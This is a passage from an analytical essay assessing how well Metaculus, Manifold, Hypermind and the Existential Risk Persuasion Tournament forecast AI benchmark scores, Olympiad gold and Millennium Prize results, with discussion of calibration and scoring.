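Opposite errors like these can cancel. Suppose the outcomes of 20 benchmark questions are spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the forecasts, and those of 20 questions about computing power are spread evenly between 0 and the 50th. Together, the 40 outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to the 100th percentile, although forecasters were too low on every benchmark question and too high on every computing question. Counting coverage would not reveal the problem either, because the 90% ranges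 would contain 18 of the 20 outcomes in each category, which is the expected share. The only sign of it in the misses would be that both benchmark misses were above the range and both computing misses were below it.

The ranges may also have been too narrow in a way the pooled result doesn't show. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. In a well-calibrated set, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median would be that low. If about half of the 69 outcomes were below the median, at least 17 or so were below the 10th percentile, when about seven would be expected. That is a quarter of all outcomes instead of a tenth. The test Prieto used could easily have missed this 15-point gap, because with 69 questions it rejects an even spread only when the gap is about 16 percentage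 points or more.

The benchmark questions are probably the most informative about AI itself. Prieto points out that the computing questions partly concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they don't test how well forecasters handled the faster progress that followed.

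Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than an even spread over the question's whole scale. A 70% share can still reflect good forecasting, since even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread over the 11 possible totals on only two rolls in three. The average score is more informative, at 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus (higher is better). Part of that gap may come from timing, since many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site.

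### Metaculus's record on all its AI questions

Metaculus published its own analysis in 2023, after a critic described its AI forecasts as near chance. The analysis covered every resolved AI question, including those in the tournament, and averaged each forecast's score over the time the question was open.

| Lower is better | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
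| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numeric questions. It treats a forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the answer be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores. The uninformed forecast gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads its probability evenly across the possible answers to every numeric one.

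The numeric forecasts clearly contained information. When Metaculus resampled the 88 questions to test how much luck affected the score, the community did as badly as the even spread less than 0.1% of the time. But a good average score doesn't show that the ranges were wide enough. In the discussion of the analysis, a Metaculus researcher noted that the community had been overconfident on its worst numeric questions, and that making the forecast even more confident had worsened the scores. This fits the excess of very low outcomes in the tournament, though the two findings are partly based on the same questions.

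The 64 yes-or-no questions are enough to show some skill. In a simplified case, a well-calibrated forecaster who always says either 29% or 71% should score about 0.206. If the outcomes were coin flips, the same forecaster would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring 0.207 or better on 64 independent questions. AI questions are probably not fully independent, which weakens this evidence, but the community probably did know something.

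Sixty-four questions are far too few to establish whether the stated probabilities were accurate. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with both good and fairly bad calibration. Sorting the questions into five groups by forecast leaves about 13 in each. If 13 events each have a 70% chance, between 6 and 12 of them will happen about 97% of the time, so an observed rate of 46% or 92% would be unremarkable.

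The score also depends on the choice of questions. The community scored 0.237 on the smaller set that the critic used. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with the many AI questions that have resolved since 2023, so the more recent evidence comes from individual questions.

### Olympiad medals and Millennium problems

Archived Metaculus pages show what the community expected on particular dates. Two questions concern gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In October 2024, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a median of July 2026. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of November 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), which was about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a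 programming contest, also had a final median of November 2025. In November 2025, Metaculus members expected somebody, human or AI, to solve the next Millennium Prize problem in September 2031.

| Milestone | Forecast read in | 50% range | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold, open-source AI | October 2024 | March 2025 to October 2028 | Closed systems reached gold level in July 2025 | Not early |
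| Mathematical Olympiad gold, public language model | December 2024 | June 2025 to August 2026 | Unreleased models reached gold level in July 2025 | Not early |
| Informatics Olympiad gold | At closing | March 2025 to December 2026 | February 2025 | Early |
| Next Millennium Prize problem solved | November 2025 | October 2028 to February 2036 | September 2026 | Early |

The July 2025 results came from experimental models at Google and OpenAI, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes, so they do not settle either of the first two questions. No open or public model had reached gold before then, which rules out an early miss.

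A quarter of outcomes should come before the 50% range begins, and two of these four did. Four independent, well-calibrated forecasts would have at least two such early outcomes about 26% of the time, so this result is no reason to reject the ranges. The informatics medal fell outside its range by only a few weeks.

The Millennium forecast's median was five years too late, but its range was tolerable. If we assume that the forecast implied the same chance of a solution in each year, the chance of one by September 2026 was about 8% or 9%, so the outcome was outside an 80% range but inside a 90% one. Manifold's traders were similarly surprised. In December 2025, traders in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of success at 3% before 2026 and 13% before 2027. If the results of autumn 2026 count, the outcome fell between the 3rd and 13th percentiles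 of that forecast.

Asking the question differently produced a better forecast. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed by early 2025 with a probability of 58%, from 182 forecasters. Later that year, the 61 forecasters on the date question gave less than a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028, even though the two questions covered nearly the same event and the evidence for fast progress had grown. AI Impacts found a similar gap when it asked researchers about human-level AI in two different ways.

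The Metaculus community also got some easy questions right. On *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a solution before July 2025, and there was none. A list of famous surprises would omit that question and make the platform look worse than it was.

### Why a late reading flatters a forecast

Forecasts usually improve as the resolution date approaches, because less is left to predict. By November, it is easy to give a narrow range for the year's best benchmark score, but someone making plans in January needs the January range.

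Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a public disagreement. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, put it above 16%. The market soon fell from 58% to 40% when one trader bet against it. It stood at 45% on 12 July 2025 and jumped to 93% a week later, when OpenAI announced its result. It eventually resolved to yes. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36 for the early price of 40%, 0.30 for the price a week before the announcement and 0.005 for the price just after it, so nearly all of the improvement came from traders reacting to the announcement.

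A date forecast read shortly before the event can score better than an earlier one on error in years but worse by percentile. In November 2025 Metaculus members expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in December 2059. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the projection on another Metaculus question was still in the 2040s in July 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts the central estimate at 2035 only days before a proof was announced on 20 November 2026. The error thus fell from 33 years to about 9. But if we assume a constant yearly chance of a proof, the November 2025 forecast implied about a 2% chance of one within the next year, while the last forecast implied well under a 1% chance of one within the next few days. The proof therefore came at a lower percentile of the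 last forecast.

Mowshowitz adds that many members don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. Old forecasts are a weakness of platforms that collect opinions, whereas on a busy market somebody would have had a reason to trade against an outdated price.

A reviewer can avoid the problem by choosing a calendar date and scoring every question that was open then. Scoring the forecasts made a year before each event is less reliable because it leaves out milestones that haven't happened yet. In the tournament, Prieto found no relation between a forecast's score and the time from closing to resolution, but most of those gaps were about two years or less.

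### Thin trading

Traders correct a market's errors only if they find it worth the trouble, and few bother with distant events. Suppose a contract on something five years away costs 10 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 3. Betting against it ties up 90 cents for five years to earn 10, a return of about 2% a year if the market pays no interest, so the trader may well leave the price alone. The person who pushed the Olympiad market down to 40% complained that the money would be locked up for years.

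The effects of a small crowd are sometimes visible in the prices. The Manifold market on 129 conjectures had 19 traders, and its prices implied a 65% chance that AI would solve one before 2032 but only 63% before 2033, even though any solution before 2032 would also count as one before 2033. Metaculus has the same problem with small crowds. In January 2025, 14 people had answered its question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is about Millennium Prize problems, and their combined forecast was a 39% chance of success before 2030. By June 2026 there were 17 forecasters and the forecast was 27%, even though AI had become much better at mathematics. One or two people can cause a change like that. The question's scale also started in 2030, so a forecaster could not distinguish a solution in 2026 from one in 2029.

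Prices can also overshoot when traders arrive. In the week after the Riemann announcement, real-money odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the new price was an overreaction. If prices were well calibrated, at most one in ten contracts priced at 5% would ever reach 50%, because half of those that did would have to pay out.

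### What counts as winning

Contracts on the same event can resolve in opposite ways. Polymarket also had a contract on AI winning Olympiad gold in 2025, and Struct, a site that records its trades, shows about $1 million in volume from 929 traders. Under the rules, the outcome depended on two prize competitions, and neither had declared a winner. The last trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, months after two companies had announced gold-level results and Manifold's market had paid out on "yes". That price was almost exactly right under the contract's rules, but very misleading as a forecast of what AI could do.

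Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had similar terms, relying on confirmation from the committee behind one of those competitions and the sponsor of the other. It traded at around 30 cents in the spring of 2025. Some of the difference from Manifold's 45% in July may have been doubt about whether a win would be officially confirmed, but it's impossible to tell how much from the prices alone.

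People who agree on the subject of a bet may still have different events in mind. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained that his 8% was for an AI built before the contest began, and that he would have given about 10% if attempts were allowed until the end of the year. Metaculus tries to avoid disputes over what a question means by following its written terms closely, and it annuls a question if events overturn one of its assumptions. Annulled questions receive no score, so they are left out of the platform's record.

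The Millennium questions have the same difficulty. The Metaculus question with 17 forecasters requires an AI "operating independently" and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof meets neither condition so far. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician worked on it with Anthropic's Claude and released it as computer code. Kalshi's contracts depend on an official award, and in June 2026 they gave a 3% chance of one before 2027. In December, the Clay Institute said that mathematicians must understand the proof and broadly accept it before it awards the prize (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million*, 2026). The 3% will probably turn out to be a good forecast of when the institute awards a prize, but it did not forecast when AI would solve the problem.

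## The 2021 contest on four AI benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Hypermind, a platform that rewards forecasters for accuracy, ran it. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether the first results fell inside the 90% ranges.

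### The first results

A score counted if a paper or an AI company's official channel reported it by the deadline, even if the model was not public. The forecasts in the table date from August 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above |
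| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

The forecasters missed the MATH result by a wide margin. According to the Planned Obsolescence essay *Language models surprised us*, they thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Metaculus' follow-up question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, describes the MMLU result as also significantly outside their intervals. The two vision results were inside the ranges, though Steinhardt noted that both were some way from the centre.

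If the four ranges were independent and well calibrated, the probability of two or more misses would be about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both measure language models, and what helps on one tends to help on the other. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on technical writing. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) calculated how much Minerva would have raised the MMLU record, which was held by DeepMind's Chinchilla. On the science and mathematics subjects, which are 19 of MMLU's 57, Chinchilla scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. Using the better model for each part would have raised the total by (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points.

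If the MATH and MMLU ranges always hold or fail together, two or more misses happen when that pair fails, or when the pair holds and both vision ranges fail. The probability of this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² ≈ 11%. The true figure is probably between 5% and 11%, so the number of misses is weak evidence, and the size of the MATH miss is better evidence.

Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that only the robustness benchmark fell short, since this might mean that AI's abilities were advancing faster than its safety. But this is weak evidence, because it is a single result and it fell within its forecast range.

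### Whether the contest itself was to blame

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, and the limit varied from question to question. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about this in 2021, before any results were in. He said all of the forecasts would have had much longer tails if the site had allowed them. So some of the "90%" ranges were narrower than their forecasters wanted.

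The cap probably matters for MMLU and hardly at all for MATH. Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that Lifland's 90% range would have included the MMLU outcome without the cap. On MATH, Lifland had not used the full width available. With a tool as flexible as Metaculus's, Lifland would have put more weight on high scores, but was still 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile. If we excuse the MMLU miss, one miss in four remains, the very large one on MATH. Well-calibrated 90% ranges would produce at least one miss in four about a third of the time.

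Lifland's forecasts elsewhere also suggest that software was only part of the problem. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (Lifland, 2022) reviews a long record on Metaculus, where Lifland was one of the top-ranked members. Too many outcomes had landed in the least likely 5% of Lifland's distributions, and Lifland concluded that "my tails are, on average, not long enough". In the 2022 round on Hypermind, Lifland missed badly on both language benchmarks but still came 70th of 146, because the rest of the crowd missed them too.

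The forecasters may also have been unlucky with timing. Steinhardt says that the Minerva result came out on the day the forecasts resolved, and Planned Obsolescence dates it one day earlier. The previous published record was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of around 20%. If Google had waited a few days, the official outcome would have been below the median forecast of 12.7%, and reviewers of the contest might have judged the forecasters slightly too optimistic about mathematics.

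I don't think this rescues the forecast, because a delay would only have moved the miss to the following year.

The 2021 median for June 2023 was 21%, less than half of what Minerva had already scored. The timing shows that progress can come unevenly. One paper raised the record from 7% to 50%, so a sensible forecast for June 2022 needed to put substantial probability near 7% and some far above it.

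The prizes were also small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question among the 60 to 70 participants. Steinhardt considered whether participants had put in too little effort, or forecasters used to geopolitics lacked the expertise for these questions.

A separate forecast answers much of this. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, around $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that put no limit on the shape of the distribution. The 50.3% of June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. In other words, well-paid specialists with no cap had given about a 25% chance to a score that high four years later. Spread evenly over five years, 25% is 5% a year, and since scores usually climb with time, the chance they would have given to June 2022 was presumably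 lower. That makes the result a miss or a near miss for them too. (Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, so these are not two independent witnesses.)

Steinhardt did no better in 2021. Planned Obsolescence quotes his reaction to the crowd's median forecast of 52% for 2025: "I'm not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%."

The forecasters had reasons for caution. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Lifland later thought the main errors were underestimating how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3 and paying too little attention to how fast scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI systems passed the human score in about a year and a half.

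### A better forecast for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following June. They came out of a one-hour meeting in which the research group listed considerations, looked up facts, made first guesses, argued, and then revised. For MATH, they approached the number from several directions:

- *The chance that nothing happens.* Leading language models had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year, which implies an 18% chance of none in the next twelve months. For large projects aimed at mathematics, the chance of none was about 33%. Allowing for the overlap, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.
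- *Known ways to improve.* Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. A better way of choosing, more training data and better step-by-step reasoning could each add several points. If somebody tried, the median gain was 21 points, which would bring the score to 71%.
- *The trend.* Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first jump, and at 60% of the old pace the score would be 71%.

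Steinhardt then raised the median to 73%, partly because Metaculus members expected 74%. The final 80% range was 55% to 90%. For MMLU, Steinhardt used similar reasoning to reach a median of 82% and a 50% range of 77% to 89%.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of these forecasts. Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. However, after a year of being told that they had underestimated progress, people ended up with a forecast for MATH that was slightly too high. The last 50% range on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 70.7% to 79.5%, just above the outcome.

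Hypermind's forecasters could also forecast again, since their questions for 2023 stayed open until mid-August 2022. On MATH, their July median was 64.1% and their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's. The outcome fell inside it, so Steinhardt rated their forecast above his own. On MMLU, their July median was 72.5%, and the outcome was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that this median looked too low, since merely combining Chinchilla and Minerva would give 74.2%. One reader wondered whether old forecasts that nobody had updated were lowering the crowd's median. Another participant stayed out of the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before it was public.

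Over the two years, Hypermind's ranges missed three of six outcomes. All three misses were on language benchmarks, and each time the range was too low. Well-calibrated ranges would miss at least three of six independent outcomes less than 2% of the time, but these outcomes were plainly not independent.

Two outcomes near the middle of Steinhardt's ranges are also less impressive than they sound. GPT-4 produced the MMLU score, and a version of GPT-4 with further training produced the MATH score, so both outcomes depended on one model. The ranges were wide, too. A record can't go down, so in July 2022 the record MATH score for June 2023 had to be between 50.3% and 100%. Somebody who knew only this and spread the probability evenly over that span would have had an 80% range of about 55% to 95%, hardly wider than Steinhardt's. The MATH outcome would have been at the 39th percentile of that distribution,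 and the MMLU outcome at the 58th percentile of a similar one. On the interval score, where lower is better, Steinhardt gets 35 for MATH and the even spread gets 40.

The hour of research made Steinhardt's MMLU forecast slightly sharper, but its greater advantage over Hypermind's was that it allowed for a large gain.

When Steinhardt reviewed the reasoning behind the forecast, it held up fairly well. Steinhardt estimated that GPT-4's size and training accounted for about 11 points of the gain on MATH, and that teaching the model to write out its solutions step by step accounted for another 8. Steinhardt had expected both kinds of improvement but had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. The improvement at the top of the list, a better way of choosing among many answers, also arrived and added about 10 points, but it didn't count because the researchers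 had trained it on data that the rules excluded. With those points, the outcome would have been near 80%, at roughly the 68th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st.

### 2024 and 2025

By June 2024 Google had reported 91.1% on MATH, with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus members about the best score by January 2025 in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. That question resolved at 94.8%, so the best score by June 2025 was at least that high.

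| MATH score on 30 June | Hypermind median, August 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | About 91% |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8% |

Hypermind's 2021 forecast for 2025 had a range of roughly 40% to 60%, which the cap may have narrowed. A range twice as wide, from 30% to 70%, would still have missed by about 25 points. The misses in the table are not independent, however, because once Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, the scores for 2023 and 2024 were certain to beat the forecasts of 21% and 31%. Only the 2025 forecast could still have been right, and the record passed its median within a year.

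The Metaculus medians from July 2022 look far better, though they had the great advantage of coming after Minerva. They were also good on MMLU, at 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90.0% by the end of 2023, and LLM Stats' *MMLU*, a table of reported scores, lists 91.8% for OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. The 2025 forecast may have been a little high.

Small gaps near the top of a scale can be misleading, though. For MATH in 2025, Metaculus members expected the best system to get 12% of the problems wrong, but it got at most 5.2% wrong, less than half as many. That error of about 7 percentage points sounds minor next to Hypermind's 43.

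The final forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly right, but OpenAI had already announced a score of about 95% in September 2024, and the question stayed open until January 2025. By then the best scores on MATH were close to the maximum. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), which tracked models on a 500-problem sample of MATH, had a top score of 96.4% in January 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

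## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, as the first year of the Hypermind contest was ending, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, began the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked specialists and skilled generalists about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and rewarded them for persuading each other. It also asked shorter-range questions, such as what the best scores on MATH and MMLU would be. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one purpose was to find out over the coming decades whether people who are accurate about the near future are also accurate about the distant future.

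### Who took part, and what they had to state

The generalists were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that mostly came due within two years. The specialists came from universities, research labs and think tanks. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, 169 people in all. Those two numbers must be the wrong way round, because Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists answers from 88 superforecasters to the questions on AI risk, and the institute's full report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

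The tournament had four stages and ran until the end of October. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined separate online groups of superforecasters or experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, argued again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

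For questions about quantities, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The 5th and 95th form a 90% range, which AI Impacts never asked for directly in its surveys. The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 counting each date and part separately, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The four AI outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three were about 2024 scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Google and OpenAI models that reached gold level in July 2025 each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points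 out of 42, the minimum a student needed for gold.

For test scores, the institute's summary doesn't specify whether "the probability of the outcome" means the chance of that score or higher, or the chance of a band of scores around it. If the 21% for MATH was the chance of that score or higher, the outcome was well above the experts' median, but if it was the chance of a narrow band, the outcome could have been at the centre of their forecast. The "or higher" reading fits the AI experts' published final forecast for MATH in 2024, which had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. The record in June 2024 was 91.1%, and a straight line between those two points gives a 17% chance of reaching it, reasonably close to the published 21.4%.

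The table uses that reading. As in Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament, a high percentile means that AI progressed faster than expected.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Percentile | Superforecasters' probability | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score in 2024 | 21.4% | 79th | 9.3% | 91st |
| MMLU score in 2024 | 25% | 75th | 7.2% | 93rd |
| QuALITY score in 2024 | 43.5% | 57th | 20.1% | 80th |
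| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 91st | 2.3% | 98th |

If the reading is right, the experts' 90% ranges contained all four outcomes and the superforecasters' contained three. As with the first Hypermind results, one miss in four is not unusual.

The percentiles are less flattering than the coverage. All eight are above the 50th. Over many questions, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster gives to "this score or higher" should average 50%. On the three benchmarks, the superforecasters averaged 12% and the experts 30%. If the three outcomes were independent, the probability of an average that low would be $0.366^3/6$, or about 0.8%, for the superforecasters and $0.899^3/6$, or about 12%, for the experts. (The numbers in the numerators are the sums of each group's three probabilities.)

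However, the same few language models accounted for much of the progress on all three benchmarks. If the outcomes were completely dependent, they would count as only one observation, and the two probabilities would be about 12% and 30%. So there is some evidence that the superforecasters' distributions were too low, but little evidence against the experts' distributions apart from the direction of their errors.

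That calculation excludes the Olympiad question because it could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI won early, so counting it would bias the sample toward early surprises. The benchmark questions had a fixed date and would have resolved whatever the score. The Olympiad was still a clear miss for the superforecasters. Their 2.3% was well below the 8% that Paul Christiano had given a similar event earlier in 2022, and the 40% that Manifold's traders gave it after their early sell-off. The experts' 8.6% was close to Christiano's figure and just inside a 90% range.

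### How one result moved the range on MATH

The superforecasters' range for MATH would have failed badly if the tournament had ended after its first stage. In Steinhardt's comparison of the forecasts, their first-stage 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. The median date of those forecasts was in July 2022, and Google's Minerva had already scored 50.3% at the end of June. The superforecasters therefore gave a 5% chance to a gain of more than about five points in about two years.

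Steinhardt's explanation is that they hadn't noticed Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt adds that the experts may have heard the news before the deadline. A range ending at 55% misses the June 2024 record of 91.1% by 36 points. That miss alone adds 722 to the interval score, where lower is better.

By October the superforecasters' 95th percentile had risen, probably by more than 30 points, to somewhere below the experts' 95%. Some participants had by then read Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind results, and one wrote that they took it as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The correction was sensible, but a 90% range for a date two years away should allow for results the forecaster has not heard of, and this one extended barely past a result that already existed.

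Even the revised ranges soon looked too narrow. In August 2023, Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecasts at the time to estimate the probability that the 2024 scores would exceed the tournament's 95th percentiles. That probability would ideally be near 5%, though a year of fast progress could have raised it even if the ranges were sound when made.

| Metaculus' chance, in August 2023, of a score above the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
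|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters because their whole distribution was higher, even though the gap between their median and 95th percentile was smaller. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH, 80.7%, was almost the same as the experts', but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, and Metaculus forecasters gave only a 7% chance to any score above that.

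The record on MATH stayed just below the experts' upper limit. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025, so even at the end of 2024 the record was 0.2 points below that limit. The superforecasters' limit was lower. The June record of 91.1% was probably still below it, as the institute's 9.3% implies, but the record may have passed it by the end of the year.

### Computing prices and the cost of training

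Some of the tournament's forecasts about computing failed even sooner. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023) compared them with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ computing operations in 2024, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already above that range.

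Part of the reason is the same as for the first MATH forecast. Hadshar reports that some participants worked from old price data and, without realising it, predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Their ranges may have been a fair reflection of how fast prices change, but they started from the wrong place. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the question asked about the retail price of a chip on its release and Epoch AI's estimate may not match that definition exactly.)

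The superforecasters also gave a median forecast of $35 million, with a 95th percentile of $70 million, for the computing cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of that cost had passed the median by 2023. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If most of that was computing for a single run, this outcome was above the range too.

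Discussion made the experts' forecast on this question worse. They started well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecast after hearing the other side, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Teams that favoured low numbers argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. These are reasonable arguments for a low median but weaker ones for a low 95th percentile, because each could prove wrong within two years, and one company willing to spend more would be enough to push the result above the range.

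Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions, and so few AI specialists did that Hadshar grouped them with experts from other fields. Across the tournament, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction.

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | What happened |
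|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The median hydrogen forecasts were too low by a factor of about two, and the median carbon capture forecasts were too high by a factor of 32 for the superforecasters and 60 for the experts. Medians don't show whether the outcomes fell inside the 90% ranges, but the experts' range for carbon capture would have had to be proportionally very wide to reach from their median of 0.60 down to the outcome of 0.01.

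These misses count against explaining the AI results by saying that forecasters are too conservative about technology in general. In 2022 companies had announced large hydrogen and carbon capture plants, and forecasters who believed them expected too much. Building a plant takes permits, money and years of construction, whereas a lab could raise a benchmark score by training one better model.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on all six of these questions, four on AI and two on climate. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected fast change in general, as well as because they knew the field. These two explanations are hard to separate with only six questions and different experts in each field.

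### Why the two groups scored about the same

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile of a bell curve, which was not statistically significant. On the four AI outcomes, however, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

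A group that does much worse on a few questions can still tie overall by doing slightly better on many others. If each AI outcome were a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the score be at least this high?", the superforecasters' Brier score on the four AI questions would average 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, where lower is better. Now suppose that the other 34 questions were all about unlikely events that didn't happen, and that the superforecasters gave each of them 2% while the experts gave 17%. The superforecasters would do better by 0.0285 per question, or 0.97 in total. That is slightly more than the 0.94 they lost on AI, so the two groups would finish about level. The 2% and 17% are invented, but many of the real questions did concern low-probability events that never occurred.

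Parity also shows only how accurate the groups were relative to each other. When both miss the same outcome by a wide margin, the error hardly affects their ranking.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants did do far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The institute attributes the simple rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change worked very well for carbon capture, but for MATH it would have meant a score of 50.3% in 2024, about 41 points too low. The rule could still match the forecasters overall because the AI questions carried little weight in the average.

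The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median balances guesses that are too high against guesses that are too low, but it can't correct an error that most participants share, and on the AI questions most of them guessed too low.

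### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

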